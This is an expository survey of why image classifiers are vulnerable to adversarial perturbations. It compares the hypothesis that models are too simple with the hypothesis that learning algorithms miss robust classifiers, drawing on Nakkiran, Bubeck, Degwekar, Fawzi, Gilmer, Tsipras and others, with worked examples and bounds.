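# Do adversarial examples come from classifiers that are too simple or from learning algorithms that miss robust ones?

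## Adversarial examples and the possible explanations for them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a neural network that had labeled the photograph correctly then puts it in a different class. Researchers studied such attacks on spam filters as early as 2004. Interest grew sharply after Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in image-recognition networks in 2013, and attacks on speech recognition followed.

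Researchers still do not agree on why adversarial examples exist. Most theoretical work concerns two kinds of explanation. According to the first, the classifiers in use are too simple, because resisting small perturbations requires a more complex function than classifying ordinary inputs correctly. According to the second, the kinds of classifiers in use can be robust, but learning algorithms miss the robust ones, either because finding them is computationally hard or because gradient descent, the standard way of training a network, settles on fragile solutions.

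### Standard loss, adversarial loss and the size of a perturbation

A classifier f takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns a label. Inputs and their correct labels y come from some probability distribution. The standard loss is the chance of an error on an ordinary input:

standard loss = Pr[ f(x) ≠ y ]

For the adversarial loss, an adversary who knows both f and x may add any perturbation Δ up to a fixed size ε:

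adversarial loss = Pr[ f(x + Δ) ≠ y for some Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε ]

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses both the standard loss and the adversarial loss. Robust accuracy is one minus the adversarial loss, and a classifier is robust if its adversarial loss is low at a stated ε. The adversarial loss is never smaller than the standard loss, because the adversary can leave the input unchanged.

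The size ‖Δ‖ of a perturbation has two common meanings. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any one pixel. Suppose a grey image has four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, where 0 is black and 1 is white. With an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.1, the adversary can change every pixel by 0.1, for example to 0.3, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The ℓ2 size is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which for this perturbation is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. An adversary with an ℓ2 limit of 0.2 could instead change only one pixel, from 0.5 to 0.7. The same ℓ∞ limit permits a larger ℓ2 size in larger images. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers per image, so the usual ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale) permits an ℓ2 size of up to 1.7.

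Definitions of a successful attack also differ. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) separates three: the prediction changes, the prediction is wrong for the altered input, or the prediction differs from the correct label of the original input. The formula above is the third. The three are nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the perturbation is too small to change what the picture shows. They differ for a perfect classifier, which can change its prediction under a perturbation but is never wrong about the altered input.

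### Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

The main defence is adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues gave it in 2017. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower a loss L, a smooth measure of how wrong the output is, averaged over the training examples. Adversarial training puts the worst perturbation inside the average:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + Δ), y) ]

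The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which the algorithm tackles with projected gradient descent. Starting from an image, it computes how the loss changes with each pixel, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the result back to within ε of the original if it has gone further. Ten such steps of length ε/5 are typical. The algorithm then turns to the outer minimum, the defender's problem, and adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed images with their original labels. Training alternates between the two.

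Researchers measure robust accuracy by attacking every test image and counting those that the network still labels correctly. The result is an upper bound, which a stronger attack can lower but not raise. Finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, and Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) caution in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* that a failed attack does not imply that no errors exist.

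In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) trained one network architecture on CIFAR-10 both ordinarily and adversarially, then attacked both networks with perturbations of ℓ∞ size 0.031. After ordinary training, the network classified 93.8 per cent of clean test images and 0.0 per cent of attacked ones correctly. After adversarial training, the figures were 83.5 and 43.5 per cent. The adversarially trained network still classified about 93 per cent of its training images correctly under attack, so much of the shortfall on test images came from robustness failing to generalize.

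### Why random noise does so little

Nakkiran points out that networks readily learn to tolerate random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones that fool them. Any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for this difference. The noise-robust loss replaces the adversary's choice of Δ with a random draw from the same range, and current methods easily make this loss small.

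The gap between the effects of random noise and adversarial perturbations can arise in a linear model. Suppose the model adds up n pixel values with weights of +1 or −1 and decides by the sign of the total. If each pixel moves by ε up or down at random, most of the changes cancel and the total shifts by roughly ε√n. An adversary who matches the direction of every change to the sign of its weight shifts the total by the full εn. For an image with 3,072 pixel values, the adversarial shift is about 55 times as large as the random one. A model whose usual margin lies between those two shifts will usually classify noisy images correctly but misclassify attacked ones. This arithmetic does not explain why training would produce such a model if a more robust one was available.

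### Three lists of explanations

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classification algorithm is vulnerable to adversarial examples. A robust classifier may not exist. One may exist, but identifying it may take too much training data. Limited data may be enough in principle, but the computation may be intractable. Or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet.

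Later the same year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, identified a case missing from the list. A robust classifier might exist, and we might even be given it, but computing its output for a given input might take an infeasible amount of time. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, presented the resulting five cases as "worlds".

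Nakkiran assumes that robust classifiers exist and proposes his own hypotheses about why they are harder to obtain than standard ones. Hypothesis A is that learning a robust classifier takes more examples, hypothesis B that it takes more computation, and hypothesis C that the classifier itself has to be more complex, for instance by having more capacity (the range of functions that a class of models can represent, often measured by the number of parameters).

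| Explanation | Bubeck and colleagues | Nakkiran | Degwekar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | Hypothesis 1 | Ruled out at the start | World 1 |
| Robust classifiers exist, but none runs in feasible time | Missing at first, then 1′ | C, extreme form | World 2 |
| An efficient one exists, but learning it takes too much data | Hypothesis 2 | A | World 3 |
| The data suffice, but the learning computation is intractable | Hypothesis 3 | B | World 4 |
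| Efficient learning is possible, and the method is still missing | Hypothesis 4 | C, mild form, or none | World 5 |

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn call their four possibilities mutually exclusive, while Nakkiran says his can overlap. Both are right about their own lists. The first list works like a series of yes-or-no questions, each arising only if the previous answer was favourable. Nakkiran's possibilities compare robust classification with standard classification, and a robust classifier can need more data, more computation and more parameters at once.

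Hypothesis C, the claim that models are too simple, does not correspond to a single one of the five worlds. If a robust classifier needs an infeasible amount of computing time, this is World 2. In a milder case, which seems at least as relevant to practice, the robust classifier is too complex for today's networks but a larger network could easily compute it. If that larger network can also be learned, this is World 5, and finding the missing "right algorithm" partly means searching a richer class of models. Nakkiran built artificial tasks of both kinds.

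The claim that learning algorithms are inadequate also covers two situations. In World 4, no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier. In World 5, an efficient algorithm can, but gradient descent on current networks does not. Nakkiran gives an example that fits both families of explanation. If adversarial training with stochastic gradient descent fails although robust networks exist, the algorithm may be too weak to find them, and the networks it does find may also be too simple to be robust. A failure of adversarial training therefore does not by itself favour either family.

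Degwekar and colleagues also warn that the scheme is coarse. They define the worlds using polynomial running time as a proxy for feasibility and high constant accuracy as a proxy for success. Polynomial time describes how running time grows as tasks get larger without limit, but CIFAR-10 is a single task of fixed size. Assigning a real dataset to a world therefore always takes some judgement.

### The case that no robust classifier exists

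Both families of explanations assume that a robust classifier exists. If none does, neither applies, so we need to answer the arguments for World 1 first.

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives the most general explanation. It models images as the output of a generator: draw a vector z of d independent standard normal numbers, and pass it through a function g to get an image g(z). Any classifier of images therefore also divides up the space of vectors z. The simplest division into two halves is by whether the first number in z is positive. About 95 per cent of vectors have a first number between −2 and 2, so a shift of length 2 can move nearly every vector across the boundary. The length of z is about √d, which is 10 when d is 100 and 100 when d is 10,000, so the shift gets smaller relative to z as the dimension grows.

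No boundary that splits a standard Gaussian distribution in half leaves fewer points close to the other side than a flat one. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if a region holds half the probability, the points within distance t of it hold at least Φ(t), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Only a flat boundary attains this minimum. The inequality is an instance of isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes every smooth function nearly constant on most of the probability mass.

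The last step carries the result from vectors to images. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the generator, the largest rate at which its output can change as its input moves. A shift of length t in z then changes the image by at most Lt. For any classifier that gives no class more than half of the probability, the share of images whose label some perturbation of size η can change is at least

1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

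At η = 2L this comes to 0.83. If the images are scaled to a typical length of about √d, a perturbation of 2L is tiny whenever L is much smaller than √d. The theorem does not depend on architecture or training, so if its premises held for photographs, no amount of capacity or computation would help.

Fawzi and colleagues also compared the limit with real networks, and the results weaken the theorem as an explanation. For images modelled on CIFAR-10, with d = 100, the bound implies that at least a quarter of images have an adversarial perturbation no longer than 10 per cent of the image's length. When they tested an ordinarily trained network of the Wide ResNet type, the most fragile quarter of images had adversarial perturbations no longer than 0.02 per cent of the image's length. Adversarial training raised that figure to 0.2 per cent. The networks were thus 50 to 500 times more fragile than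 the theorem requires, so they had not reached the limit set by geometry.

The premise about the generator can also be challenged. Bubeck and colleagues suggest that a generator able to fit real photographs may need a value of L so large that the bound becomes uninformative. A single smooth generator for all classes also implies that an image of a cat can change gradually into an image of a truck, with every image in between belonging to the distribution. Fawzi and colleagues themselves note that a model with a separate generator for each class is non-smooth.

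A related theorem by Shafahi and colleagues assumes that the images of each class are spread over the space of possible pixel values, with a density below some fixed limit. More recently, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank high-resolution images to a range of smaller sizes and estimated the volume each class occupies. This volume shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, so the density limit has to grow exponentially, and the theorem may no longer guarantee anything. Yet across many architectures, adversarial examples became easier to construct at higher resolution. Dimension therefore matters, but apparently not for the reason the theorems give. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in geometry and data or in the architecture of the networks.

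### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer and colleagues used an artificial task in which the data distribution is known exactly. Half of the data lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 around the same centre, and the classifier has to determine which sphere a point is on. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. But when they searched along the surface of the inner sphere, they found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. The closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

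Their theorem explains this by the error rate alone. In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. Errors are as far as possible from the other points when they form a single cap around a pole, but even a cap covering 1 per cent of the surface reaches almost to the equator, where most of the other points lie. The average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n for a model of accuracy p in n dimensions. With n = 500, this is about 0.10 at an error rate of 1 per cent, and doubling the distance requires cutting the error rate to about two in a million. Three different networks, trained on various amounts of data, all came close to this bound.

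The theorem reduces the problem of explaining why adversarial examples exist to explaining why any errors remain. It does not apply to a classifier without errors, and such a classifier is easy to write down for this task. Bubeck and colleagues point out that a linear model on the length of the input is enough. It compares the length with 1.15, so no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below 0.15 can change the answer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a more general method that reaches near-perfect robust accuracy on this task from a modest amount of data. The nearest-neighbour rule fails because two random points on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, while a point on the outer sphere is only about 1.64 from one on the inner sphere.

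Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan count the spheres as evidence for World 1, though only for specific models and training algorithms. That qualification greatly weakens the evidence, because a robust classifier for the spheres exists, runs fast and is learnable, which makes them a World 5 task on which standard training does badly. Other experiments by Gilmer and colleagues support this conclusion. A network that squares its hidden values can represent the exact solution, and it learned that solution when given unlimited fresh data. When trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million samples, but most of the 500 coefficients that define its boundary were outside the correct range. When the researchers trained that network from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, because average loss kept falling while worst-case loss rose.

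The theorem also does not carry over neatly to images. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 per cent of the data and whose average ℓ2 distance from the data is 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network with a slightly lower error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, which is closer than its error rate required.

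### Human vision as a counterexample

Nakkiran dismisses World 1 in a single sentence because humans appear to classify images robustly. Bubeck and colleagues also count this as evidence against World 1, but acknowledge that the human error rate is not zero. Fawzi and colleagues take the observation seriously, but conclude from it that if human vision does withstand small perturbations, no smooth, high-dimensional generator can describe natural images.

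The argument from human robustness is good but less rigorous than it sounds. Attacks on networks succeed because the attacker can compute how every pixel affects the output, and nobody can do that for a person. Human robustness has therefore been measured only against much weaker attacks, and by the standard applied to networks those measurements are an upper bound. On the other hand, the labels in image datasets are themselves human judgements, and it is hard to see what would count as a human error on a perturbation that people cannot perceive.

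*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) takes human perception as proof that robust classifiers exist, but warns that this does not mean they can be learned from data. Human vision is shaped by evolution and years of experience, so it may draw on information that 50,000 labelled photographs do not contain. It is therefore evidence against World 1, in which no robust classifier exists, but not against the worlds in which learning one is hard.

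### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues computed the exact ℓ∞ distance from each image to its nearest neighbour with a different label in four standard datasets. If two images from different classes are less than 2ε apart, an adversary who can move each image by up to ε can push both to the same midpoint, where no classifier can label both correctly. This obstacle disappears if every such pair is further apart.

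| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures exclude a few bad images, such as duplicates with conflicting labels, from SVHN (three of 73,257) and Restricted ImageNet. Without these images, every distance exceeds 2ε, by a factor ranging from 1.5 to 22.

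Separation of this kind guarantees that a robust classifier exists. If the classes are at least 2r apart, one such classifier assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest point. An unperturbed input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a perturbation smaller than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its classification doesn't change. The distance to each class also changes no faster than the input does, so the function behind this classifier is smooth.

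This rebuts one well-known argument that accuracy and robustness must conflict. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which every accurate classifier is fragile. Yang and colleagues point out that its classes overlap, and that the conflict arises only for perturbations at least as large as the distance between the class averages.

The measurement has limits, some of which the paper acknowledges. It covers only the images in the datasets. The distribution behind them may well contain closer pairs, although the test sets suggest that these are rare. The classifier in the proof needs to know the full extent of every class, including images that nobody has collected. The distances in the table are between different classes, so they don't show how close a new photograph of a dog will be to any dog in the training set, which someone with a finite sample would need to know to use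 the rule. Separation is therefore evidence that a robust classifier exists, but it doesn't indicate how complex that classifier is, how many examples it takes to find, or how long the search would take.

Yang and colleagues trained standard networks by a robust method and included the test images in the training data. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network classified 99.99 per cent of test images correctly under attack. The same architecture and training method, with a different optimiser and no access to the test images, reached 41.8 per cent. A network of ordinary size can therefore represent a function that is robust on the whole benchmark, which rules out the crudest version of the claim that such networks are too simple. The experiment does not show whether such a network can also represent a function that is robust on new images, which may take much more capacity than fitting images it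 has already seen.

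## When simple classifiers cannot be robust

Nobody can test directly whether networks of ordinary size are complex enough to be robust on new photographs. For simpler models and artificial data, researchers have proved that every classifier in a certain class is fragile, even though a robust classifier exists outside that class. The proofs build on an older argument about linear models.

### The argument that networks are too linear

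Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that the networks are too linear. A linear classifier predicts by the sign of its score, a weighted sum of the n coordinates of the input. An adversary can shift this score by εn when the weights are +1 and −1, as in the earlier example, and in general by

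ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average absolute weight. With enough coordinates, many invisible changes can therefore add up to a large one.

Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. One common part, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for linear models to work on deep networks too. Their fast gradient sign method is similar to projected gradient descent but takes only one step, which moves every pixel by the full ε. They tested it with ε = 0.25 on MNIST digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The error rate of a linear model that tells 3s from 7s rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent, and a deep network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4 per cent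 of the attacked images. When a shallow linear classifier and the deep network both misclassified an image made to fool the deep network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time.

Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that a linear model cannot keep its output constant around every training point and still give different outputs at different points. A network with a hidden layer can, if the layer is wide enough, because such a network can approximate any reasonable function. But this does not guarantee that training will find the robust function. When they built networks from quadratic units, every version that was non-linear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate even on its training data. In their view, models that are easy to train are also easy to fool, so the 2014 paper contains early forms of both explanations.

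### What high dimension contributes

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found a gap in the argument. If weights and pixel values keep the same distributions as images get larger, the score of an unperturbed image also grows in proportion to n, so the ratio between the adversary's shift and the original score stays constant. They checked this by enlarging MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7 per cent. Fooling them on 99 per cent of the digits required ℓ2 perturbations of 4.6 and 31 respectively, a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

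They also built a high-dimensional task on which a linear classifier is robust. In each image, the left half is random noise and the right half is all black or all white. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, so the only way to change its answer is to shift the right half past mid-grey, where a person would also be unsure.

High dimension and linearity are therefore not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. The adversary's limit ε must also be large relative to the average evidence per coordinate. In the black-and-white task, every useful pixel differs by 1 between the classes, so the adversary needs ε = 0.5. If each pixel differed by only 0.04, the adversary would need just 0.02. High dimension matters because thousands of such weak clues can still add up to an accurate classifier.

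Another objection is to extending the linear explanation from linear models to networks. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of the input space and changes slope where two regions meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its fast-gradient adversarial example usually lie in different regions, and that the slope changes more often along the adversarial direction than along random ones. It concludes that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false. The finding rules out the claim that a network is exactly linear between the two images. It does not rule out a weaker version of the explanation, because the number of slope changes does not show how large they are, and the attack works as long as the loss keeps rising.

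### A task that calls for a quadratic classifier

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, attributed adversarial examples to the low flexibility of classifiers relative to the difficulty of the task. Their example uses tiny images that contain either one vertical or one horizontal line. In the 2 × 2 pixel version, line pixels start at 1 and background pixels at 0. They then add a small number a to every pixel of the vertical images and subtract it from every pixel of the horizontal ones.

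A linear classifier can't detect the direction of the line, but it can add up the four pixels and compare the total with 2. This classifies every image correctly. It is also fragile, because changing every pixel by a brings the total to the boundary. With a = 0.05, this perturbation has an ℓ2 size of 0.1, and no other linear classifier with perfect accuracy does better on average. A quadratic classifier can take the differences between diagonally opposite pixels and multiply them:

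(top left − bottom right) × (bottom left − top right)

The product is +1 for vertical lines and −1 for horizontal ones, whatever the value of a, because a change in overall brightness cancels out. To reach the boundary, an adversary has to make two diagonally opposite pixels equal, which takes a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.71.

For linear classifiers in general, Fawzi and colleagues proved an upper limit on robustness. If the two classes are equally common and the classifier has no constant term, the average distance from an input to the boundary is at most

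½ × (distance between the average images of the two classes) + 2 · M · R

where M is the greatest length of an input and R the error rate. Objects in photographs vary so much in position and shape that the average images of two classes can be nearly the same. Any accurate linear classifier is then fragile, however much data or computation went into it.

They tested the idea by training classifiers to tell handwritten 4s from 5s, and in this test the more flexible classifiers were both more robust and more accurate. All images had length 1, and the nearest image of the other digit was on average 0.72 away. The smallest perturbation they found that changed the classifier's answer averaged 0.08 for a linear classifier, 0.19 for a quadratic one, 0.24 for a cubic one and 0.32 for the most flexible type. The error rate on new images fell from 7.0 per cent for the linear classifier to 0.5 per cent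 for the most flexible. The perturbation sizes come from an imperfect search, so the true ones may be smaller, and telling two digits apart is an easy task.

### Nakkiran's first construction

The bound on linear classifiers does not show whether the same models could be accurate under random noise, and we need to explain the contrast between random and adversarial noise. Nakkiran designed a task with all the required properties, in which the simple classifiers are the linear ones. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the n input coordinates is an independent weak clue, equal to y with probability 0.51 and to −y with probability 0.49.

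Suppose n = 100,000 and the classifier adds up all the coordinates. For inputs with label +1, the sum has a mean of 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 316. The classifier makes an error only when the sum falls more than six standard deviations below its mean, which happens about once in eight billion inputs. If an adversary can change each coordinate by up to 0.03, it can lower the sum by 3,000. The mean becomes −1,000, and the classifier gets about 99.9 per cent of inputs wrong. Random changes from the same range mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by about 5.

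To be robust, a classifier only needs to round each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding. If the adversary moves a coordinate from 1 to 0.97, rounding returns it to 1, so the attack has no effect. The same is true for any ε below 1. Rounding is not linear, so this classifier is outside the simple class.

Adding up all the coordinates with equal weight is only one linear classifier, and Nakkiran's theorem covers every choice of weights. The proof compares two quantities. For a label of +1, the mean score is 0.02 times the sum of the weights, so it is at most 0.02 times the sum of their absolute values, which can be written ‖w‖₁. The adversary can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁. If ε is greater than 0.02, the mean score under attack is negative, and the classifier is right only when chance lifts the score by at least (ε − 0.02)‖w‖₁. A standard inequality for sums of independent variables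 limits the probability of this to

exp( −(ε − 0.02)² ‖w‖₁² / (2‖w‖₂²) )

where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights. Because ‖w‖₁ is never smaller than ‖w‖₂, robust accuracy is at most exp(−(ε − 0.02)²/2), and no number of coordinates can bring the adversarial loss to zero.

Nakkiran's note gives the mean per coordinate as 0.01 and states the theorem for every ε between 0.01 and 1. The mean is 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, and the theorem fails for ε below 0.02. For example, at ε = 0.015 and n = 1,000,000, the sum of the coordinates has a mean of 20,000 and a standard deviation of 1,000. An adversary who can shift the sum by 15,000 almost never changes its sign. The error affects the range of ε for which the theorem holds, but not the idea behind it.

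The guarantee for arbitrary weights is also weak. It implies an adversarial loss of at least 11 per cent at ε = 0.5, but only 0.005 per cent at ε = 0.03. It is weak mostly because it also has to cover classifiers that use very few coordinates, which are robust, but not usefully so.

### Accuracy against robustness among linear classifiers

A classifier that uses only one coordinate is wrong on 49 per cent of ordinary inputs. No perturbation smaller than 1 can change the sign of that coordinate, so the classifier's adversarial loss is also 49 per cent. Using more coordinates makes a linear classifier more accurate but also gives the adversary more coordinates to exploit.

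Nakkiran's second theorem describes this trade-off for linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1. If such a classifier uses k coordinates, its robust accuracy is at most exp(−(ε − 0.02)²k/2), by the argument above. Its standard loss is at least 0.49ᵏ, the chance that all k coordinates are wrong at once. Eliminating k gives

adversarial loss + (standard loss)^γ ≥ 1, where γ = (ε − 0.02)² / (2 ln(1/0.49))

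At ε = 0.5, γ is about 0.16. A linear classifier with a standard loss of 1 per cent then has an adversarial loss of at least 52 per cent, and one with a standard loss of one in a million has an adversarial loss of at least 89 per cent. At ε = 0.03, the inequality barely constrains the adversarial loss, because a classifier errs far more often than in the rare case where every coordinate is misleading. A normal approximation to both losses shows the trade-off at this ε more clearly.

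| Coordinates used | Standard loss | Adversarial loss at ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% |
| 33 | 45% | 45% |
| 1,001 | 26% | 62% |
| 10,001 | 2.3% | 84% |
| 100,001 | about 1 in 8 billion | 99.9% |

If a classifier sums at most 33 coordinates, the adversary can shift the sum by less than 1, which is too little to change the sign of an odd whole number. Beyond 33, each gain in accuracy reduces robustness. Adversarial training can't avoid this tradeoff if it searches only among linear classifiers, and at best it finds one that is slightly better than guessing. The task itself doesn't force the tradeoff, because a classifier that uses rounding is almost perfectly accurate and robust.

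### Is the trade-off in the data or in the model?

Adversarial training also lowers ordinary accuracy on real images. One possible explanation, suggested in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), is that the data force a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. The paper's artificial task resembles Nakkiran's, with an added strong feature that equals the label with probability 0.95. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted slightly towards the label. With d = 10,000 and a shift of 0.04, the average of the weak features predicts the label almost perfectly.

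An adversary with ε = 0.08 can move every weak feature from a lean of 0.04 towards the right label to a lean of 0.04 towards the wrong one. Consider an attacked input of class +1 whose strong feature is correct. Its strong feature points to +1 and its weak features point to −1. An untouched input of class −1 whose strong feature happens to be wrong looks exactly the same. A classifier with very high accuracy has to label that untouched input −1, so it gets the attacked one wrong. If p is the reliability of the strong feature, any classifier with a standard loss of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

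δ · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 this bound is 19δ, so a classifier that is right on 99 per cent of ordinary inputs is right on at most 19 per cent of attacked ones. The bound applies to classifiers of every complexity, even with unlimited data. A classifier can still reach 95 per cent on both ordinary and attacked inputs by using only the strong feature, and adversarial training of a linear model produces such a classifier.

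In Nakkiran's task, the weak clues take only the values +1 and −1. A small perturbation cannot turn one value into the other, so attacked inputs never coincide with inputs of the other class, and a classifier can undo the attack by rounding. The normally distributed features in Tsipras and colleagues' task have no such gap between values, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the data rather than, as in Nakkiran's task, from the class of models that people search.

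Measurements on a single kind of network do not show whether the data or the models cause the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can improve ordinary accuracy when training examples are few, most clearly on MNIST, but reduces it when examples are plentiful. Both explanations are consistent with this result. With a richer class of models, the trade-off should persist if the data cause it and shrink if the models do.

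Yang and colleagues measured a separation between classes in image datasets. That favours Nakkiran here, because the proof by Tsipras and colleagues applies only when classes overlap under attack. Tsipras and colleagues also write that, even if a perfect robust classifier exists, current models may rely on fragile features for their accuracy and lose some of it when training removes those features. This explanation does not require the data to force the trade-off, and it is compatible with Nakkiran's.

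### Tasks that only a slow classifier can solve robustly

Nakkiran's second construction shows that robustness can require much more than rounding, the small addition that was enough in the first. It uses a function g that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of n bits and is average-case hard, meaning that every algorithm below a certain running time is wrong on nearly half of all strings. A function chosen by tossing a coin for each string works, since it has no pattern to exploit and a table of its values has 2ⁿ entries.

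To generate an input, draw a random string z, compute the label g(z), and present both the string and a giveaway coordinate:

x = (ε · g(z), z), with label y = g(z)

On ordinary inputs, a classifier can avoid all errors by checking whether the first coordinate is 0 or ε. An adversary with limit ε can set that coordinate to 0 every time. Rounding still recovers each bit of the string z as long as ε is below ½, so a classifier can be perfectly robust, but only by computing g(z). That takes exponential time, and any faster classifier does hardly better than guessing against this adversary.

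In this short version, random noise of size ε would also blur the giveaway coordinate. The full version repeats the giveaway n times, each as the difference between two coordinates that are individually random. All coordinates have the same distribution, so none stands out. A simple classifier can withstand random noise by combining all the pairs, but an adversary can still cancel every difference.

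Nakkiran concedes that a function this hard is unlikely to occur in nature. He suggests a milder version in which g is hard only for the classifiers in use, such as networks of a certain size. A network could then be accurate by using the fragile clue, but a robust one would have to be large enough to compute g.

Degwekar and colleagues strengthened the construction for adversaries who can overwrite some coordinates completely. Such an adversary could change a single bit of z and thereby change g(z), and no classifier could repair the damage. They therefore store the string in an error-correcting code, a longer string of m bits with enough redundancy that a decoder can recover the original after up to m/8 of the bits have changed. The two classes are

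class 0: ( 0, Encode(z, g(z)) )  
class 1: ( 1, Encode(z, 1 − g(z)) )

The first bit again reveals the class, and an adversary who overwrites it reduces every efficient classifier to guessing. A slow classifier can decode the rest, compute g(z) and compare it with the stored value, even if the adversary changes an eighth of the code. This task therefore has classifiers that are robust to large perturbations, but none of them is efficient. The argument adapts to any standard of efficiency, because it needs only a function that is too hard for efficient classifiers to compute but possible for others.

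This construction is still unnatural in one way, because whoever generates the data has to compute g, which is as hard as classifying robustly. A second version avoids this with a one-way permutation, a rearrangement of the n-bit strings that is easy to apply and hard to undo. The generator picks a string, applies the permutation, and publishes the result with one bit of information about the original string. A robust classifier has to undo the permutation, but the generator never does. This version relies on the unproven cryptographic assumption that one-way permutations exist.

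A third version has no giveaway bit. One class contains the strings of a random linear code, which are all the strings that satisfy certain parity checks, and the other contains the same strings with every bit flipped. Linear algebra separates the two easily until an adversary flips about a tenth of the bits. Separating them then means decoding a noisy string from a random code, which the authors assume is infeasible even for a classifier prepared with unlimited time to study the code. However, the adversary flips bits at random, so the task doesn't reproduce what makes image classifiers puzzling, which is that they tolerate random noise well.

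### What the account predicts, and how far the constructions reach

If image classifiers are fragile because they are too simple, as Nakkiran suggests, more data and longer training will not make a fixed class of models robust. Moving to a richer class should raise robust accuracy and reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy that comes with it.

A classifier can withstand attacks on its training examples and still be too simple to be robust on new ones. In Nakkiran's first task, no linear model can do well on new examples under attack, but one can do well on its training examples. With n = 100,000 and 1,000 training examples, the weights of one such model are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The score then favors the correct label by about 140,000 on average for a training example and about 40,000 for a new one. With ε = 0.03, an adversary can shift either score by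 about 90,000, so the model is robust on nearly every training example and almost no new ones. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues mostly withstood attacks on its training examples, but that alone does not show that it had enough capacity to be robust on new ones.

The main objection is that Nakkiran constructed these distributions for his proofs. His theorems establish that a need for complexity can explain fragility, and he claims no more than that. The first construction is also limited to linear classifiers, whereas a network with one hidden layer can easily round its inputs. The second would apply to image networks only if photographs combined easy, fragile clues with an underlying problem too hard for those networks, and neither construction is evidence that they do.

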